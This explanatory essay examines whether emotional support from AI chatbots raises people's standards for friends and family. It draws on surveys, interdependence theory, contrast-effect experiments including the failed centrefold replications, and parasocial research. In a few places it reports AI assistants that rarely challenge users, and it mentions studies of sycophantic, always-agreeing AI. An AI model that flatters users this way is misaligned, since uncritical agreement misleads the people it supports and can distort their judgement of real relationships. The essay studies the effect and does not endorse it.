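# Whether AI emotional support changes what people expect from friends and family

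## What people expect from a supporter, and how AI became one

Emotional support is communication that conveys understanding and care to someone in difficulty. People have mostly had it from partners, relatives and friends, and sometimes from clergy, doctors and therapists. In the last few years, many have also turned to AI systems for it. Some use companion apps designed for social or romantic interaction, such as Replika and Character.AI. More use general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which they also use for writing, coding and looking things up. Psychologists and some AI companies now ask whether getting support this way changes what people expect from one another.

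Suppose it is midnight and Ruth cannot sleep because she has quarrelled with her sister. She could message Dan, a friend of fifteen years who knows the sister but is probably in bed. Or she could type the same thing into ChatGPT, which is still open on her laptop and will answer in seconds.

Ruth could get several kinds of support in a reply from a person or an AI assistant. "I'm sorry, that sounds miserable" is emotional support. Esteem support affirms a person's worth, strengths or point of view, as in "You've been more patient with her than anyone else in the family." Informational support gives advice or facts that bear on the problem, as in "Ring her on Sunday, she's always worse after a night shift." Real replies usually mix these. An assistant can write fluent versions of all three, but it can use a detail like the night shifts only if Ruth has mentioned it, and it can't give practical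 help such as bringing her soup.

Ruth may also message nobody, and fall asleep because she is sure Dan would answer if she asked. Psychologists distinguish the support a person has received from the support she believes is available. The two are only loosely related, and people can feel well supported in a year when they asked for almost nothing. An AI assistant that answers at any hour may therefore add to the support Ruth believes she can get even on nights when she never opens it, an effect that can't be measured by counting conversations.

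Whether a reply helps depends a good deal on how the person receiving it reads it. In 1988 the psychologists Harry Reis and Phillip Shaver described intimacy as a process. Ruth tells Dan something that matters to her, Dan responds, and Ruth interprets his response based on what she wants, fears and already believes about him. They grow closer if she feels understood (he has grasped what happened and how she feels), validated (he takes her view of it seriously) and cared for. Researchers call this judgement perceived responsiveness. Because it is Ruth's judgement, a reply from software can count as responsive if it leaves her feeling understood, and even a kind message doesn't count if she takes it for a brush-off. Feeling cared for is harder to get from AI, since it seems to depend on what Ruth thinks lies behind the words.

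### Four meanings of "expectation"

When someone worries that AI will raise Ruth's expectations of Dan, the word can mean any of four things.

- *Prediction* is what she thinks Dan will in fact do: reply at about eight, probably with a joke.
- Her *standard* is the level of support she regards as good enough, or as owed. Perhaps she thinks a close friend should reply within a day and should ask at least one question. (The comparison level of Thibaut and Kelley's theory, against which a person judges what a relationship gives, is a standard in this sense.)
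- *Preference* is whom she would choose to turn to, given the options.
- *Satisfaction* is how well she judges the support to have been, once she has had it.

Each of these can change without the others. If Dan has a new baby, Ruth will predict a slower reply, but she won't necessarily think friends owe each other less, want to talk to him less, or enjoy his answer less. If she takes her quarrel to ChatGPT because she doesn't want to wake him, her preference for that night has changed, but her view of Dan hasn't. If he replies half asleep and misses the point, she will be less satisfied with that exchange, but she may forget it within days.

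Suppose that after some months of instant and attentive answers from an AI, Ruth comes to feel that a real friend would have replied the same night. She still predicts that Dan will reply at eight o'clock, and she may still choose him, but her standard has gone up. A reply that used to please her now counts as a small failure. This is usually the change people worry about with AI and friendship, and it is harder to observe than the others. Ruth's surprise at a wrong prediction fades as she adjusts the prediction, but she can come to resent Dan for repeatedly missing her standard even when she expected him to miss it.

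The difference between these meanings shows up in data as well as in thought experiments. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had UK adults talk to an AI every weekday for four weeks. Those who talked to its warmer versions found the conversations less engaging as the weeks passed, but grew sadder about them ending. Anyone who measured only satisfaction would have concluded that the AI was losing its appeal.

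Most studies measure one of these things, but the discussion around them then shifts to another. *사람보다 네가 더 좋아* ("I like you better than people"), a Korean news report by Kim Da-un (2026), includes a survey that clearly measures preference. It asked 1,110 Gen Z job seekers who or what they turn to first with a worry, and 31% said a friend, 26% generative AI, 18% family and 13% a partner. This isn't necessarily a judgment on their families, since a job seeker might go to AI first because the worry is about a cover letter, or because her mother would fret.

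In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that routine AI use reshapes human connection. Their most direct evidence is participants' answers to a question about whether they would prefer to discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. They acknowledge that stated preferences may not match behaviour. The question also did not measure what participants thought their friends owed them. In *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), Anthropic found that Claude resisted or challenged the user in fewer than 10% of supportive conversations. The company asked what such "endless empathy" does to people's expectations of real relationships, but its data were transcripts, which could not answer that question.

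Satisfaction ratings can also mislead, because people rate things against a standard. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gallup's researchers cautioned against comparing ratings of AI companions with ratings of human friendships, since young people may expect different things of each. A "high quality" rating for a chatbot and a "medium quality" rating for a friend may not be on the same scale.

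### Three terms from the experiments

The same Gallup survey found more loneliness among young people who used AI as a companion. AI companionship may make people lonely, lonely people may look for it, or something else, such as a move to a new city, may cause both. Gallup's researchers said they could not tell which.

*Random assignment* is the standard solution to this problem. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each of their 2,028 participants to talk to one of five versions of an AI model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. Lonely and sociable people were therefore about equally common in every group at the start, so any later difference between groups that is too large to be luck must come from the version. But this isolates only the effect of a warmer AI compared with a colder one, not the effect of having an AI to talk to compared with having none.

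*Cohen's d* measures the size of a difference between two groups. It is the gap between their averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals spread around the average. If people's satisfaction with their friends has a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale, and one group averages 4 points lower than another, d is 4/20 = 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. At 0.2, the groups overlap almost entirely. A random person from the higher group is more satisfied than a random person from the lower group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

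*Mediation* is a claim about how an effect comes about. Suppose talking to an AI makes people feel more understood by it, and feeling understood by it makes them less satisfied with their friends. Researchers estimate the first link (*a*) and the second (*b*), and in the simplest models the effect through feeling understood is *a* × *b*. Any remaining effect comes about in some other way. The weak point is nearly always *b*, because researchers randomly assigned who talked to the AI but not who felt understood by it. People whose friends have let them down this month may both warm to the AI and rate their friends lower, which would produce a correlation that the AI did not cause.

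### How many people use AI for support

Estimates run from about 2% to about a third, and most of them are probably right about what they count.

The most careful US figure comes from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center report published in June. Pew surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 and asked the chatbot users among them whether they ever use one "for emotional support or advice". One in five said yes. Because about half of American adults do not use chatbots, that comes to 10% of all adults, and 4% use one for companionship. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* shows that the share falls with age, from 20% of those aged 18 to 29 to 13% of those aged 30 to 49 and 2% of those over 65. Among teenagers the share is 12%, according to a separate Pew report covered in *About 12% of U.S. teens turn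 to AI for emotional support* (Silberling, 2026).

Other surveys give much higher numbers. Among the UK adults Kirk and colleagues recruited, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Of these, 68% had used general-purpose AI and only 5% had used a product designed for companionship. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) counts 27% of American adult internet users as "AI companion users". In Gallup's survey, 68% of the young people had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion.

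Much of the gap comes from how the questions were worded. Pew asked about support or advice, and put companionship in a separate question. The UK question combined support with companionship and social interaction. Elon University's *Elon research on Americans’ use of AI companions* uses a still wider category that includes entertainment and romantic conversation. Asking about the past year also counts people who tried it only once. When Kirk and colleagues asked about regular use, the share fell to 8% weekly and 4% daily. Their sample matched the UK census, but everyone in it had agreed to take part in a study of talking to AI, so they may be keener on it than other people.

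The lowest figures count conversations or messages instead of people. Anthropic started with about 4.5 million Claude conversations, excluded those in which people were writing stories or other content, and classed 2.9% of the total as affective, meaning that an emotional or psychological need drove the exchange. Shi and colleagues give roughly 3% for both ChatGPT and Claude. These figures are compatible with the higher ones from surveys, which count people. If someone has 400 conversations with an assistant in a year and seeks emotional support in 12 of them, only 3% of her conversations are affective, but a survey would still count her as a person who uses AI for emotional support.

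These percentages also depend on how categories are defined. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that about 6% of conversations in March and April 2026 sought guidance on what to do in one's own life. This newer category includes questions about money, careers and health, so the figure does not show that support doubled in a year. Only 12% of these conversations, or less than 1% of all conversations, concerned relationships. For ChatGPT, United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of messages, while OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts "Expressing", which also includes play, at 11%. The 1.9% figure still amounts to more than 45 million of ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily messages.

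Use is therefore common, especially among young people, though most people use AI this way only occasionally. The Next Web's *AI chatbots are quietly becoming the uninvited third person in people’s relationships* (2026) cites a YouGov poll in which 13% of American adults said they had shared a secret or problem with a chatbot that they had not told any human. None of these figures measures whether people now expect more from friends and family. Pew's closest question asked chatbot users whether the tools help or hurt their relationships with other people, and 72% said neither, 15% said hurt and 13% said help. That is mildly reassuring, but people may not notice their own expectations rising gradually over months.

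### From a practical task to a personal talk

Shi and colleagues argue that emotional support from AI mostly begins by accident, while someone is using it for another task, so a lonely person downloading a companion app is not the typical case. A worker wants help with a tense email and ends up venting about the colleague. Someone drafting an apology reveals how guilty he feels. A patient preparing questions for a doctor turns out to be frightened. The assistant acknowledges the feeling, the user says a little more, and the task becomes a conversation. Shi and colleagues compare this to friendships between coworkers, which also tend to start with the work.

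It is easy to turn to AI instead of friends because trouble often comes late at night or straight after a row, when friends are asleep or are the other party to the row. People also hesitate to ask for support because they fear being judged, becoming a burden or damaging the relationship. Liu and Ishfaq (2026), in *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?*, built one of their design exercises for young adults around this hesitation. Some of their 17 participants wanted the AI mainly to help them work out what to say to the other person, so using AI can also lead people back to friends and family.

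Nobody has really measured how often people come to AI emotional support by accident. Shi and colleagues cite an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI companions, many of whom had not set out to find one. But the members of such a community are the people who became most involved. Anthropic found that coaching and counselling conversations turned into companionship only occasionally, mostly in long exchanges. The large share of UK users who rely on general-purpose AI is consistent with the accidental route but doesn't prove it, since many people may open ChatGPT because they want comfort. Still, the type of product seems to be a poor guide to how people use it. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), a study of people's relationships with chatbots, found that companionship grew out of features that assistants and companion apps share, such as constant availability and endless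 tolerance, regardless of how the products were marketed.

How people come to AI support matters because it affects what they expect from it. Someone who pays for a companion app presumably hopes for warmth, while someone who wanted help wording a text to her sister was not looking for any. According to Shi and colleagues, people are often surprised at how good the support was. Ruth may change her idea of what the assistant can do for her in one night, whereas she has had fifteen years to learn what to expect of Dan.

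## How experience with one supporter changes the standard for others

A few months of using ChatGPT can change what Ruth asks of Dan only if experience with one supporter affects what she expects from another. Psychologists usually think about this using interdependence theory, which John Thibaut and Harold Kelley set out in *The social psychology of groups* (1959, reprinted in 1986).

Thibaut and Kelley define a person's outcome in a relationship as its rewards minus its costs. When Ruth tells Dan about the quarrel, the rewards might be comfort and good advice. The costs might be waking him and owing him an hour of her time when he next has a crisis. She judges the outcome against two levels.

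The comparison level, her standard, is roughly an average of all the outcomes she knows about, from her own life or from other people's, in which the ones that come most readily to mind count for more. The comparison level for alternatives is the best outcome she thinks is available outside the relationship. This gives two simple equations:

- satisfaction = outcome − comparison level
- dependence = outcome − comparison level for alternatives

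How satisfied people are with a relationship often doesn't match how much they depend on it. A woman with a cold husband and no money of her own may be dissatisfied with her marriage but very dependent on it. Someone who has good friends and could easily make more may be satisfied without depending much on any one of them.

*Comparison processes in social exchange networks* (2010) points out that research on power in relationships has dealt almost entirely with alternatives, which affect commitment, and has neglected the comparison level. Its laboratory experiment gave initial support to the idea that the comparison level can shift with the structure of the exchange network. The worry that AI will raise people's standards is therefore about the comparison level, the less studied half of the theory.

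### A worked example

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured support on such a scale. Suppose Dan's support is worth 6 to Ruth, her comparison level is 5, and her best alternative is a cousin whose support is worth 4. Her satisfaction with Dan is 6 − 5 = 1, and her dependence on him is 6 − 4 = 2. Then she starts using AI support worth 7. Its effect on those two figures depends on how she treats it.

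| How Ruth treats AI support | Comparison level | Best alternative | Satisfaction with Dan | Dependence on Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She has none yet | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| As part of her standard, with weight 0.2 | 5.4 | 4 | 0.6 | 2 |
| As an alternative only | 5 | 7 | 1 | −1 |
| As both | 5.4 | 7 | 0.6 | −1 |
| As not comparable with friends | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

In the second row, the new comparison level is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 7 = 5.4. Ruth is less satisfied with Dan, although he has not changed. In the third row, she is as satisfied with him as before, but she now turns to AI first. Thibaut and Kelley would expect someone with negative dependence to leave a job or a marriage, but friendship is not exclusive, so Ruth can talk to ChatGPT about her troubles at midnight and still go walking with Dan on Sunday. In the last row, none of the values change.

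AI support can be worth more to Ruth than Dan's even if it comforts her less. Suppose Dan's reply is worth 8 to her, but she feels bad about waking him, which lowers the value to 6. An AI reply worth 7 is then better for her overall, because asking for it has almost no downside.

Whether AI support raises or lowers Ruth's comparison level depends on how good that support is, and the size of the change depends on the weight she gives it. If AI support were worth only 4, the same weight would lower her comparison level to 4.8 and raise her satisfaction with Dan to 1.2. With AI support worth 7, Dan would fall below her standard only if AI support made up more than half of it.

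The effect may also grow over time. If 0.2 is AI's fixed share of the average, the comparison level rises to 5.4 and stays there. But if each month of use moves the level a fifth of the remaining distance towards 7, it passes 6 in the fourth month, and Dan's support then counts as inadequate. His own replies would work against this rise, since they are also among the outcomes Ruth knows.

### How a new experience might enter the standard

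Thibaut and Kelley's average leaves open which experiences people will use as a standard. In *A theory of social comparison processes* (1954), Leon Festinger proposed that people want to know how good their opinions and abilities are, and compare themselves with others when they have no objective measure. He also proposed that they prefer to compare themselves with people like them. A club runner, for example, looks at other runners in the club and doesn't much mind being slower than an Olympic champion.

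Festinger wrote about how people judge themselves, but psychologists have since applied his idea to how people judge their relationships. Ruth has no objective measure of how soon a friend should answer, so she may go by how soon her colleagues' friends answer. Software that is always available seems too different from a friend for this kind of comparison, so on Festinger's account it should have little effect on her standard unless she comes to see it as the same sort of thing.

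Some people compare support from AI with support from other people. Maleki (2025) interviewed ten Gen Z users of Character.AI for *Beyond Dependency*. One held other people to the chatbot's standard, saying, "I want them to treat me like AI does". Another had tried venting to friends and family, who "brushed me off", and was already disappointed with them before finding the AI a better alternative. Maleki proposes a loop in which comparison makes users dissatisfied with people, and this dissatisfaction leads them back to the chatbot. The loop is plausible, but ten interviews cannot establish whether the comparison or the dissatisfaction comes first.

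A contrast effect doesn't require deliberate comparison. In Slate's *The replication crisis meets pornography* (2016), the psychologist Douglas Kenrick explained that after a hand has been in a bucket of cold water, the next thing it touches feels warmer than it is. *Beauty in abstract paintings* reports an experiment in which people rated the same paintings as more beautiful after looking at the least beautiful paintings than after looking at the most beautiful. If support works like this, three attentive paragraphs from ChatGPT at midnight will make Dan's "ugh, sisters" at eight seem less supportive. The effect should be strongest straight afterwards. It would lower Ruth's satisfaction with one message, but would change her standard only if it happened often enough for her to remember a pattern.

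The opposite of contrast is assimilation, in which a judgement moves towards whatever the person has just encountered. Norbert Schwarz and Herbert Bless showed in the early 1990s that the same reminder can produce both effects. They had German students think of politicians involved in a scandal. The students then rated politicians in general as less trustworthy, because that group included the disgraced ones. But they rated other, individual politicians as more trustworthy, because the disgraced ones served as a standard of comparison.

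The same could easily happen with AI. If someone asks Ruth how well supported she feels in general, she may include ChatGPT and answer "better than last year". If they ask about Dan, she may compare him with ChatGPT and rate him lower. A study that asked only one of these questions would find only the benefit or only the harm. Assimilation could also help Dan directly, because after many careful replies from an AI, Ruth may read care into his short ones.

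Repeated pleasures tend to wear off, which is called adaptation. The textbook *Sociological Theory* describes how the sociologist George Homans included this in his exchange theory: the more often an action is rewarded, the more often people repeat it, but only until they are satiated. Homans also thought that people are more likely to repeat an action when the reward follows quickly, which favours an assistant that answers in seconds. But a single reward may be enough to bring an abandoned habit back at full strength, so one good late-night call with a friend could revive the habit of calling them.

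Adaptation predicts that AI support will please people less as they get used to it, as happened with the warmer AI in Kirk and colleagues' experiment. In Thibaut and Kelley's terms, satisfaction can fall for two reasons. The AI's replies may have become stale, so that Ruth's outcome drops from 7 to 6. This does Dan no harm and makes the AI less of a competitor to him. Or the replies may be as good as ever, but Ruth's comparison level may have risen to meet them, in which case she now judges Dan by the higher level too. To tell which has happened, researchers would have to ask Ruth about her friends as well as the AI.

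### Whether people put AI and friends in one category

Whether AI changes the standard for friends depends a good deal on whether people regard the two as the same kind of thing. If Ruth thinks of ChatGPT as she thinks of a diary or a hot bath, it can comfort her every night without making Dan look worse. She may still turn to ChatGPT instead of ringing Dan, so AI can become an alternative to friends even when people don't judge friends against it.

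In interviews, people with AI companions categorize AI in different ways. A participant in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) said her companion suddenly went from "more like a tool" to "more like a person". *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers, concludes that companion AI is a distinctive relationship-like form and not merely a substitute for friendship. The teenagers expected their companions to remember things and keep the same manner of speaking, and they described model changes and outages as losses. However, these are standards for AI, and the teenagers may not have applied them to people.

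The clearest examples of both patterns come from *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), a study of romantic relationships with AI. One participant said of her AI partner, "He is my soulmate compared to my husband; my husband is the daily necessity". She compares the two but also gives them different roles. Eight participants regarded AI relationships as a complement to real-life romance, while others objected that romance is exclusive, which only makes sense if an AI partner counts as a partner. One of the eight admitted to using AI as a substitute whenever real-life friends were unsatisfying. This fits the third row of the table, where AI is an alternative and the standard for friends has not necessarily changed.

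An AI's design may affect the sorting. In *If I Can See You* (2026), a study of AI companions with a visible body, one participant thought that a voice-only AI constantly reminds people it is not human, but that an embodied one might not. Another expected real relationships to seem "rather flawed" after intimacy with an embodied companion. Both were imagining what would happen, so their remarks are better evidence of people's fears than of AI's actual effects.

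Two supporters can also belong to the same category in some respects but not others. Ruth might compare Dan with ChatGPT on speed, which is easy to compare, but not on loyalty or shared history, where the comparison barely makes sense. She would then expect faster replies without expecting more from friendship in general.

People may also play down a new supporter's advantages, which could keep their standards for others from rising. *Pair-Bonded Relationships and Romantic Alternatives* reviews research suggesting that people in relationships are often motivated to protect them from attractive alternatives and work to do so. A person who loves her partner may decide that a handsome colleague is probably vain. Ruth may likewise remind herself that ChatGPT is "just predicting words" when it supports her better than Dan does. But this research concerned romantic rivals, and people may not bother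 to defend a friendship against software they do not see as a threat.

### The centrefold experiments

The best-known experiments on contrast in relationships used pictures of naked people. They matter here because the people pictured were not available as partners, and in Thibaut and Kelley's theory an attractive alternative normally has to be available to affect how much someone depends on a relationship. *How attractive are your options* argues that attractive people can harm a relationship even when they are out of reach, as media figures are, and cites Kenrick's work as evidence.

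In the late 1970s, Kenrick had male students at Montana State University rate a photograph of an average-looking woman. Students who had just watched *Charlie's Angels*, a television series about three glamorous detectives, rated her as less attractive than did students who had not been watching television. However, the students did not know her and judged her only from a photograph.

Kenrick, Gutierres and Goldberg (1989) tested the same idea with people's own partners. They told heterosexual men and women that the study was about controversial art, and randomly assigned them to look at either 16 nude centrefolds of the opposite sex or 16 abstract artworks. They then asked participants how attractive they found their partner and how much they loved them. Men who had seen the centrefolds reported less attraction and less love than men who had seen the art, but women showed no such effect.

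Kenrick's explanation was that seeing beautiful women changes a man's assumptions about "the universe of possibilities". This sounds more like the alternatives explanation than the contrast one, because the man thinks he could do better whether or not his partner looks worse to him. The experiment could not separate the two explanations, even though they lead to quite different results in the worked example.

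The bigger problem was that the original study included just 30 men (Lehmiller, 2016, *3 Studies Refute Idea that Exposure to Sexy Centerfolds Harms Men's Relationships*). If they were divided evenly into two groups of 15, a simple comparison would reach statistical significance only if the observed difference was about d = 0.75 or more. Any significant difference in a study this small would therefore look large, even if the true effect was tiny.

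Rhonda Balzarini, Kiersten Dobson, Kristi Chin and Lorne Campbell (2017) ran three preregistered replications, putting their plans on record before they collected the data. Each replication had at least 120 men and 90 women. The work began as a class project, and they hoped to reproduce the effect and build on it. Kenrick advised them on the procedure and suggested using recent centrefolds. The main change was that participants took part online instead of in a laboratory.

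None of the three replications found the effect in men or women. According to Brown (2025), in *Pirate Porn Study Finds No Difference in Sexual Attitudes*, the replicators pooled their results with Kenrick's and concluded that there was no support for the original finding. Kenrick was "shocked", but called the work "one of the cleaner, nicer nonreplications".

The large effect in the textbooks is very probably wrong, but these replications could have missed a small one. FORRT, an organisation that publishes guidance on replication, describes a "small telescopes" test. Researchers calculate the effect size that the original study had only a 33% chance of detecting, then check whether the replication can rule out an effect that large. If it can, the original study was too small to be informative. For a study with 15 men per group, that effect is about d = 0.6. A replication with 60 men per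 group would detect it about nine times in ten, and three together would be very unlikely to miss it. But if the true effect were d = 0.2, the three replications, with 120 men each, would together have had only about an even chance of detecting it.

In *Study: Exposure to pornography doesn't reduce attraction and love for romantic partners* (Dolan, 2017), Balzarini gave three possible reasons for the failure to replicate the 1989 result. Nude pictures are far more common now than in 1989, so seeing a few more may no longer have any effect. The online setting or the different sample may have mattered, although an effect that appears only in a laboratory would do little harm at home. The original effect may also have been tiny or nonexistent, which seems the most likely explanation because the original result came from only 30 men.

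A newer experiment has partly revived the idea. Dolan (2025), in *Heterosexual men rate partners less favorably after pornography exposure*, describes how Alicia McLean randomly assigned 144 adults in relationships to watch half an hour of either a pornographic pirate film, the action film *Pirates of the Caribbean* or an animated pirate comedy. Participants then rated their partner's attractiveness and desirability on a scale from 3 to 27. Heterosexual men's ratings averaged 16.9 after the pornography, 21.75 after the action film and 22.39 after the comedy. Women showed no such effect.

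The gap is large, but only about 47 participants were men, so at most about 16 men watched each film. The heterosexual men were a subgroup of these, and McLean measured many other things. *Do Straight Men Ruin Everything?* (Limke-McLean, 2023), an earlier poster from the project, reported that the results changed when the analysis included only heterosexual men. Results that depend this much on who is included are weak evidence. Brown also notes that participants answered immediately after the film, so nobody knows whether the men felt differently the next day.

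### What a failed replication does to an analogy

People often argue from these experiments that, because looking at idealised bodies makes men value their partners less, talking to an AI assistant, an idealised listener, will make people value their friends less. The replications undercut the first premise, but the conclusion could still be true. *Falsifiability Is Not Optional*, which Campbell wrote with LeBel, Berger and others, argues that close replications test whether a phenomenon exists at all. These replications tested the effect of centrefolds on judgements of partners, so the effect of AI support needs its own test.

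AI support differs from centrefolds in ways that might still produce a contrast effect. A centrefold is only a picture, while ChatGPT can respond to Ruth about her own sister day after day. Participants saw 16 pictures in one session, but people may use an assistant for years. Longer exposure may matter more than a single session. In-Mind's *A primer on porn and relationships* mentions a small experiment in which people who gave up pornography for three weeks reported more commitment to their partners than people who gave up a favourite food.

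These are fair reasons to think AI might produce a contrast effect even though the centrefold result did not replicate. They also mean that the centrefold experiments would have been poor evidence about AI even if they had replicated. Some of the differences favour Dan. The men in Kenrick's study compared bodies with other bodies, whereas Ruth would be comparing a program with a man who drove her to hospital. Contrast seems to work well on paintings and on strangers in photographs, where people have little else to judge by, but Ruth has fifteen years of friendship with Dan to judge him by.

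One of Kenrick's replies to the replications also raises a problem for research on AI. "Maybe the damage has been done," he told Slate, since pornography is now everywhere and may have lowered men's attraction to their partners across the board. If so, an experiment would find no difference, because the men looking at abstract art would also be less attracted to their partners. This is too convenient as an excuse for a failed replication, but the problem is real. If most participants have already used AI for years, giving half of them a little more will not reveal a change that has happened to everyone. Experiments that vary the support itself over a longer period, such as a three-week one with sycophantic AI, test the question more directly than any analogy with centrefolds, but they too can measure only the effect of the extra exposure.

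## What earlier one-sided and online ties did to expectations

Two older kinds of relationship resemble AI support more than centrefolds do. People have long formed one-sided attachments to broadcasters and fictional characters. Since the early days of the internet, they have also taken their illnesses and troubles to strangers online. Both kinds of relationship gave people company or comfort for months or years, and researchers have asked whether they changed what people wanted from those around them.

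### Media figures as company

In 1956 the social scientists Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl described how viewers respond when a television host looks into the camera and chats as if to a friend. They answer in their heads, learn the host's habits and come to feel that they know him. Horton and Wohl called this para-social interaction, and psychologists now call a lasting bond of this kind a parasocial relationship. Part of the host's appeal is that he dependably appears at the same hour in the same good mood, however the viewer's day has gone.

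One of Horton and Wohl's examples was *The Lonesome Gal*, an American radio programme in which a woman spoke to a single imagined man as though he had just come home tired. She told him he needed rest and someone who understood him. This sounds much like a companion app, except that she said the same thing to every listener. Horton and Wohl thought it natural for lonely people to look for company in such programmes, and saw a problem only when the programme replaced real social life. They based their essay on watching and listening to broadcasts, as AURA Lab's *Parasocial interaction* points out, and ran no experiments.

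Gabriel, Valenti and Young (2016), in *Social Surrogates, Social Motivations, and Everyday Activities*, suggest why such bonds comfort people. Humans need to feel that they belong, but other people are sometimes busy or reject them, while a favourite programme is always available and can't reject anyone. American adults spend about 13% of their leisure time socialising and 56% watching television and films, and Gabriel and colleagues think some of that watching meets social needs without the viewer realising it. They call a programme, character or keepsake that does this a social surrogate.

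Jaye Derrick, Shira Gabriel and Kurt Hugenberg tested the idea in the four studies of *Social surrogacy* (2009). One was a survey of 701 people, according to the University at Buffalo's *A Warm TV Can Drive Away Feelings of Loneliness and Rejection* (2009). Respondents said they turned to favourite programmes when lonely and felt less lonely while watching. The survey is correlational, and it relies on people knowing why they switch on the television.

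The other studies were experiments. In the most informative one, participants wrote about a conflict with someone close to them. Half then wrote about their favourite programme and half about watching whatever was on. Recalling a conflict usually lowers people's mood and self-esteem and makes them feel rejected, but it had no such effect on those who then wrote about their favourite programme.

A larger experiment with video games found no such effect. In *Can Recalling A Game with Social Surrogates Replenish Belonging?*, a dissertation chapter by Sunami, 359 people wrote about a time when someone close had rejected them. Sunami then randomly assigned them to write about either a role-playing game with a story and characters or a game without them, such as Tetris. Of those who wrote about a role-playing game, 89% said they had formed a bond with a character, compared with 18% of the others.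 Yet the two groups felt almost the same sense of belonging afterwards (d = 0.05). Sunami had decided in advance to treat any effect below 0.35 as zero, and the data ruled out an effect of that size or larger.

This doesn't refute the television result. People who wrote about Tetris felt as much belonging at the end as at the start, so the rejection task may not have upset anyone, or they may have recovered within minutes. Either way, there was little lost belonging for a surrogate to restore. But it does mean the evidence for social surrogates is weaker than Gabriel and colleagues' confident account suggests.

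Even if surrogates do provide comfort, these experiments measured only that and did not ask participants what they now thought of the person they had quarrelled with. Someone who has calmed down by watching an old comedy might judge her sister more kindly, or decide she can manage without her. Murray et al., in *Seeking symbolic social bonds*, treat these attachments partly as a retreat for people who have no safe and ready chance to make new friends. On that account, people turn to television after others disappoint them, whereas the worry about AI is that people turn to it first and then become disappointed with others.

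### How media figures rank beside friends

If media figures made friends look inadequate, people devoted to a YouTuber would probably rate their friends below that YouTuber. Lotun, Lamarche and colleagues (2024) asked about this in *People perceive parasocial relationships to be effective at fulfilling emotional needs*, with 1,688 people recruited through ten YouTube creators. Each participant named someone they were close to, an acquaintance, a creator they felt they knew well and a creator they barely knew, then rated how well each met emotional needs, such as cheering them up when they were sad.

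The close friend or relative came first, followed by the favourite creator, the acquaintance and the other creator. In a second study, Lotun and colleagues found the same order among 501 British and American adults who had a strong attachment to a media figure, and it held for celebrities and fictional characters as well as YouTubers. Of the 1,087 people they screened for this study, 52% had at least one such attachment.

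Differences among the four figures people rated explained 64% of the variation in the first study's scores, after allowing for each person's tendency to score everyone high or low. That large share includes the gap between a best friend and a barely known YouTuber, so it does not measure how far the favourite creator scored above the acquaintance, which is the surprising part of the result.

Participants also rated how responsive each figure seemed. Here the favourite creator only tied with the acquaintance, and both scored below the close friend. Even a tie is odd, since the creator has never heard of the viewer. Gabriel and colleagues mention a theory that human brains did not evolve to tell real people from people on screens, which might explain it. But participants seem to have told them apart well enough when choosing who was best in a crisis.

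In a third study, Lotun and colleagues randomly assigned 896 people to write about a time when someone close had either hurt or supported them. Overall, which experience they wrote about made no difference to how responsive they found their favourite creator. Among people with high self-esteem, those who had recalled being hurt rated the creator as more responsive, but the effect accounted for only about 1% of the variation.

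These results are partly reassuring, because people can have an intense bond with an idealised figure and still think their friends are better at comforting them. But Lotun and colleagues measured what people believed each figure could do, and never put friends and creators in direct competition. A ranking also can't show whether the scores have changed over time. If Ruth's rating of Dan falls from 6.5 to 6 out of 7, he may still come first.

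### Romantic television and what partners owe each other

Research on romantic television comes closer to the question of standards. Much of it starts from cultivation theory, which the communication researcher George Gerbner developed in the 1960s and 1970s. Gerbner argued that heavy television viewers gradually come to see the world as television presents it. His best-known finding was that they overestimate how common serious crime is. Similarly, people who watch a lot of love stories might expect a partner to understand too much without being told.

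In *Does Television Viewing Cultivate Unrealistic Expectations About Marriage?*, Segrin and Nabi (2002) surveyed 285 American students who had never married. They asked how many hours of television the students watched, and how often they watched romantic comedies, soap operas, daytime talk shows and reality shows about relationships. They also asked how strongly the students agreed with statements such as "you should know each other's innermost feelings", which measure standards because they use the word "should".

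The table gives the results as standardised coefficients (β). A β of 0.23 means that if one student watches one standard deviation more romantic television than another, and the two are alike in the other respects measured, the model predicts that the first will score 0.23 standard deviations higher.

| What students reported | β for romantic programmes | β for total hours of television |
|---|---|---|
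| Expectations for intimacy | 0.23 | −0.13 |
| Passionate, idealised view of love | 0.15 | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Daydreaming about marriage | 0.39 | −0.07 (not significant) |
| Intention to marry | 0.26 | −0.09 (not significant) |

For intimacy, the difference is about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale. The average score was 4.5, so nearly all the students had very high standards whatever they watched. The largest coefficient is for daydreaming, but reverse causation also seems most likely there, because someone who daydreams about weddings will probably enjoy programmes about them. Segrin and Nabi recognised that people who are already idealistic may choose romantic programmes, and their survey can't show which came first because it was taken at one point in time.

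Students who watched more romantic programs expected more intimacy, but those who watched more television overall expected slightly less, presumably because most television is not about happy couples. Studies of AI that measure exposure in hours or messages could miss a similar difference in content. An hour with an assistant that agrees with everything Ruth says about her sister may affect her differently from an hour with one that asks what her sister might have meant.

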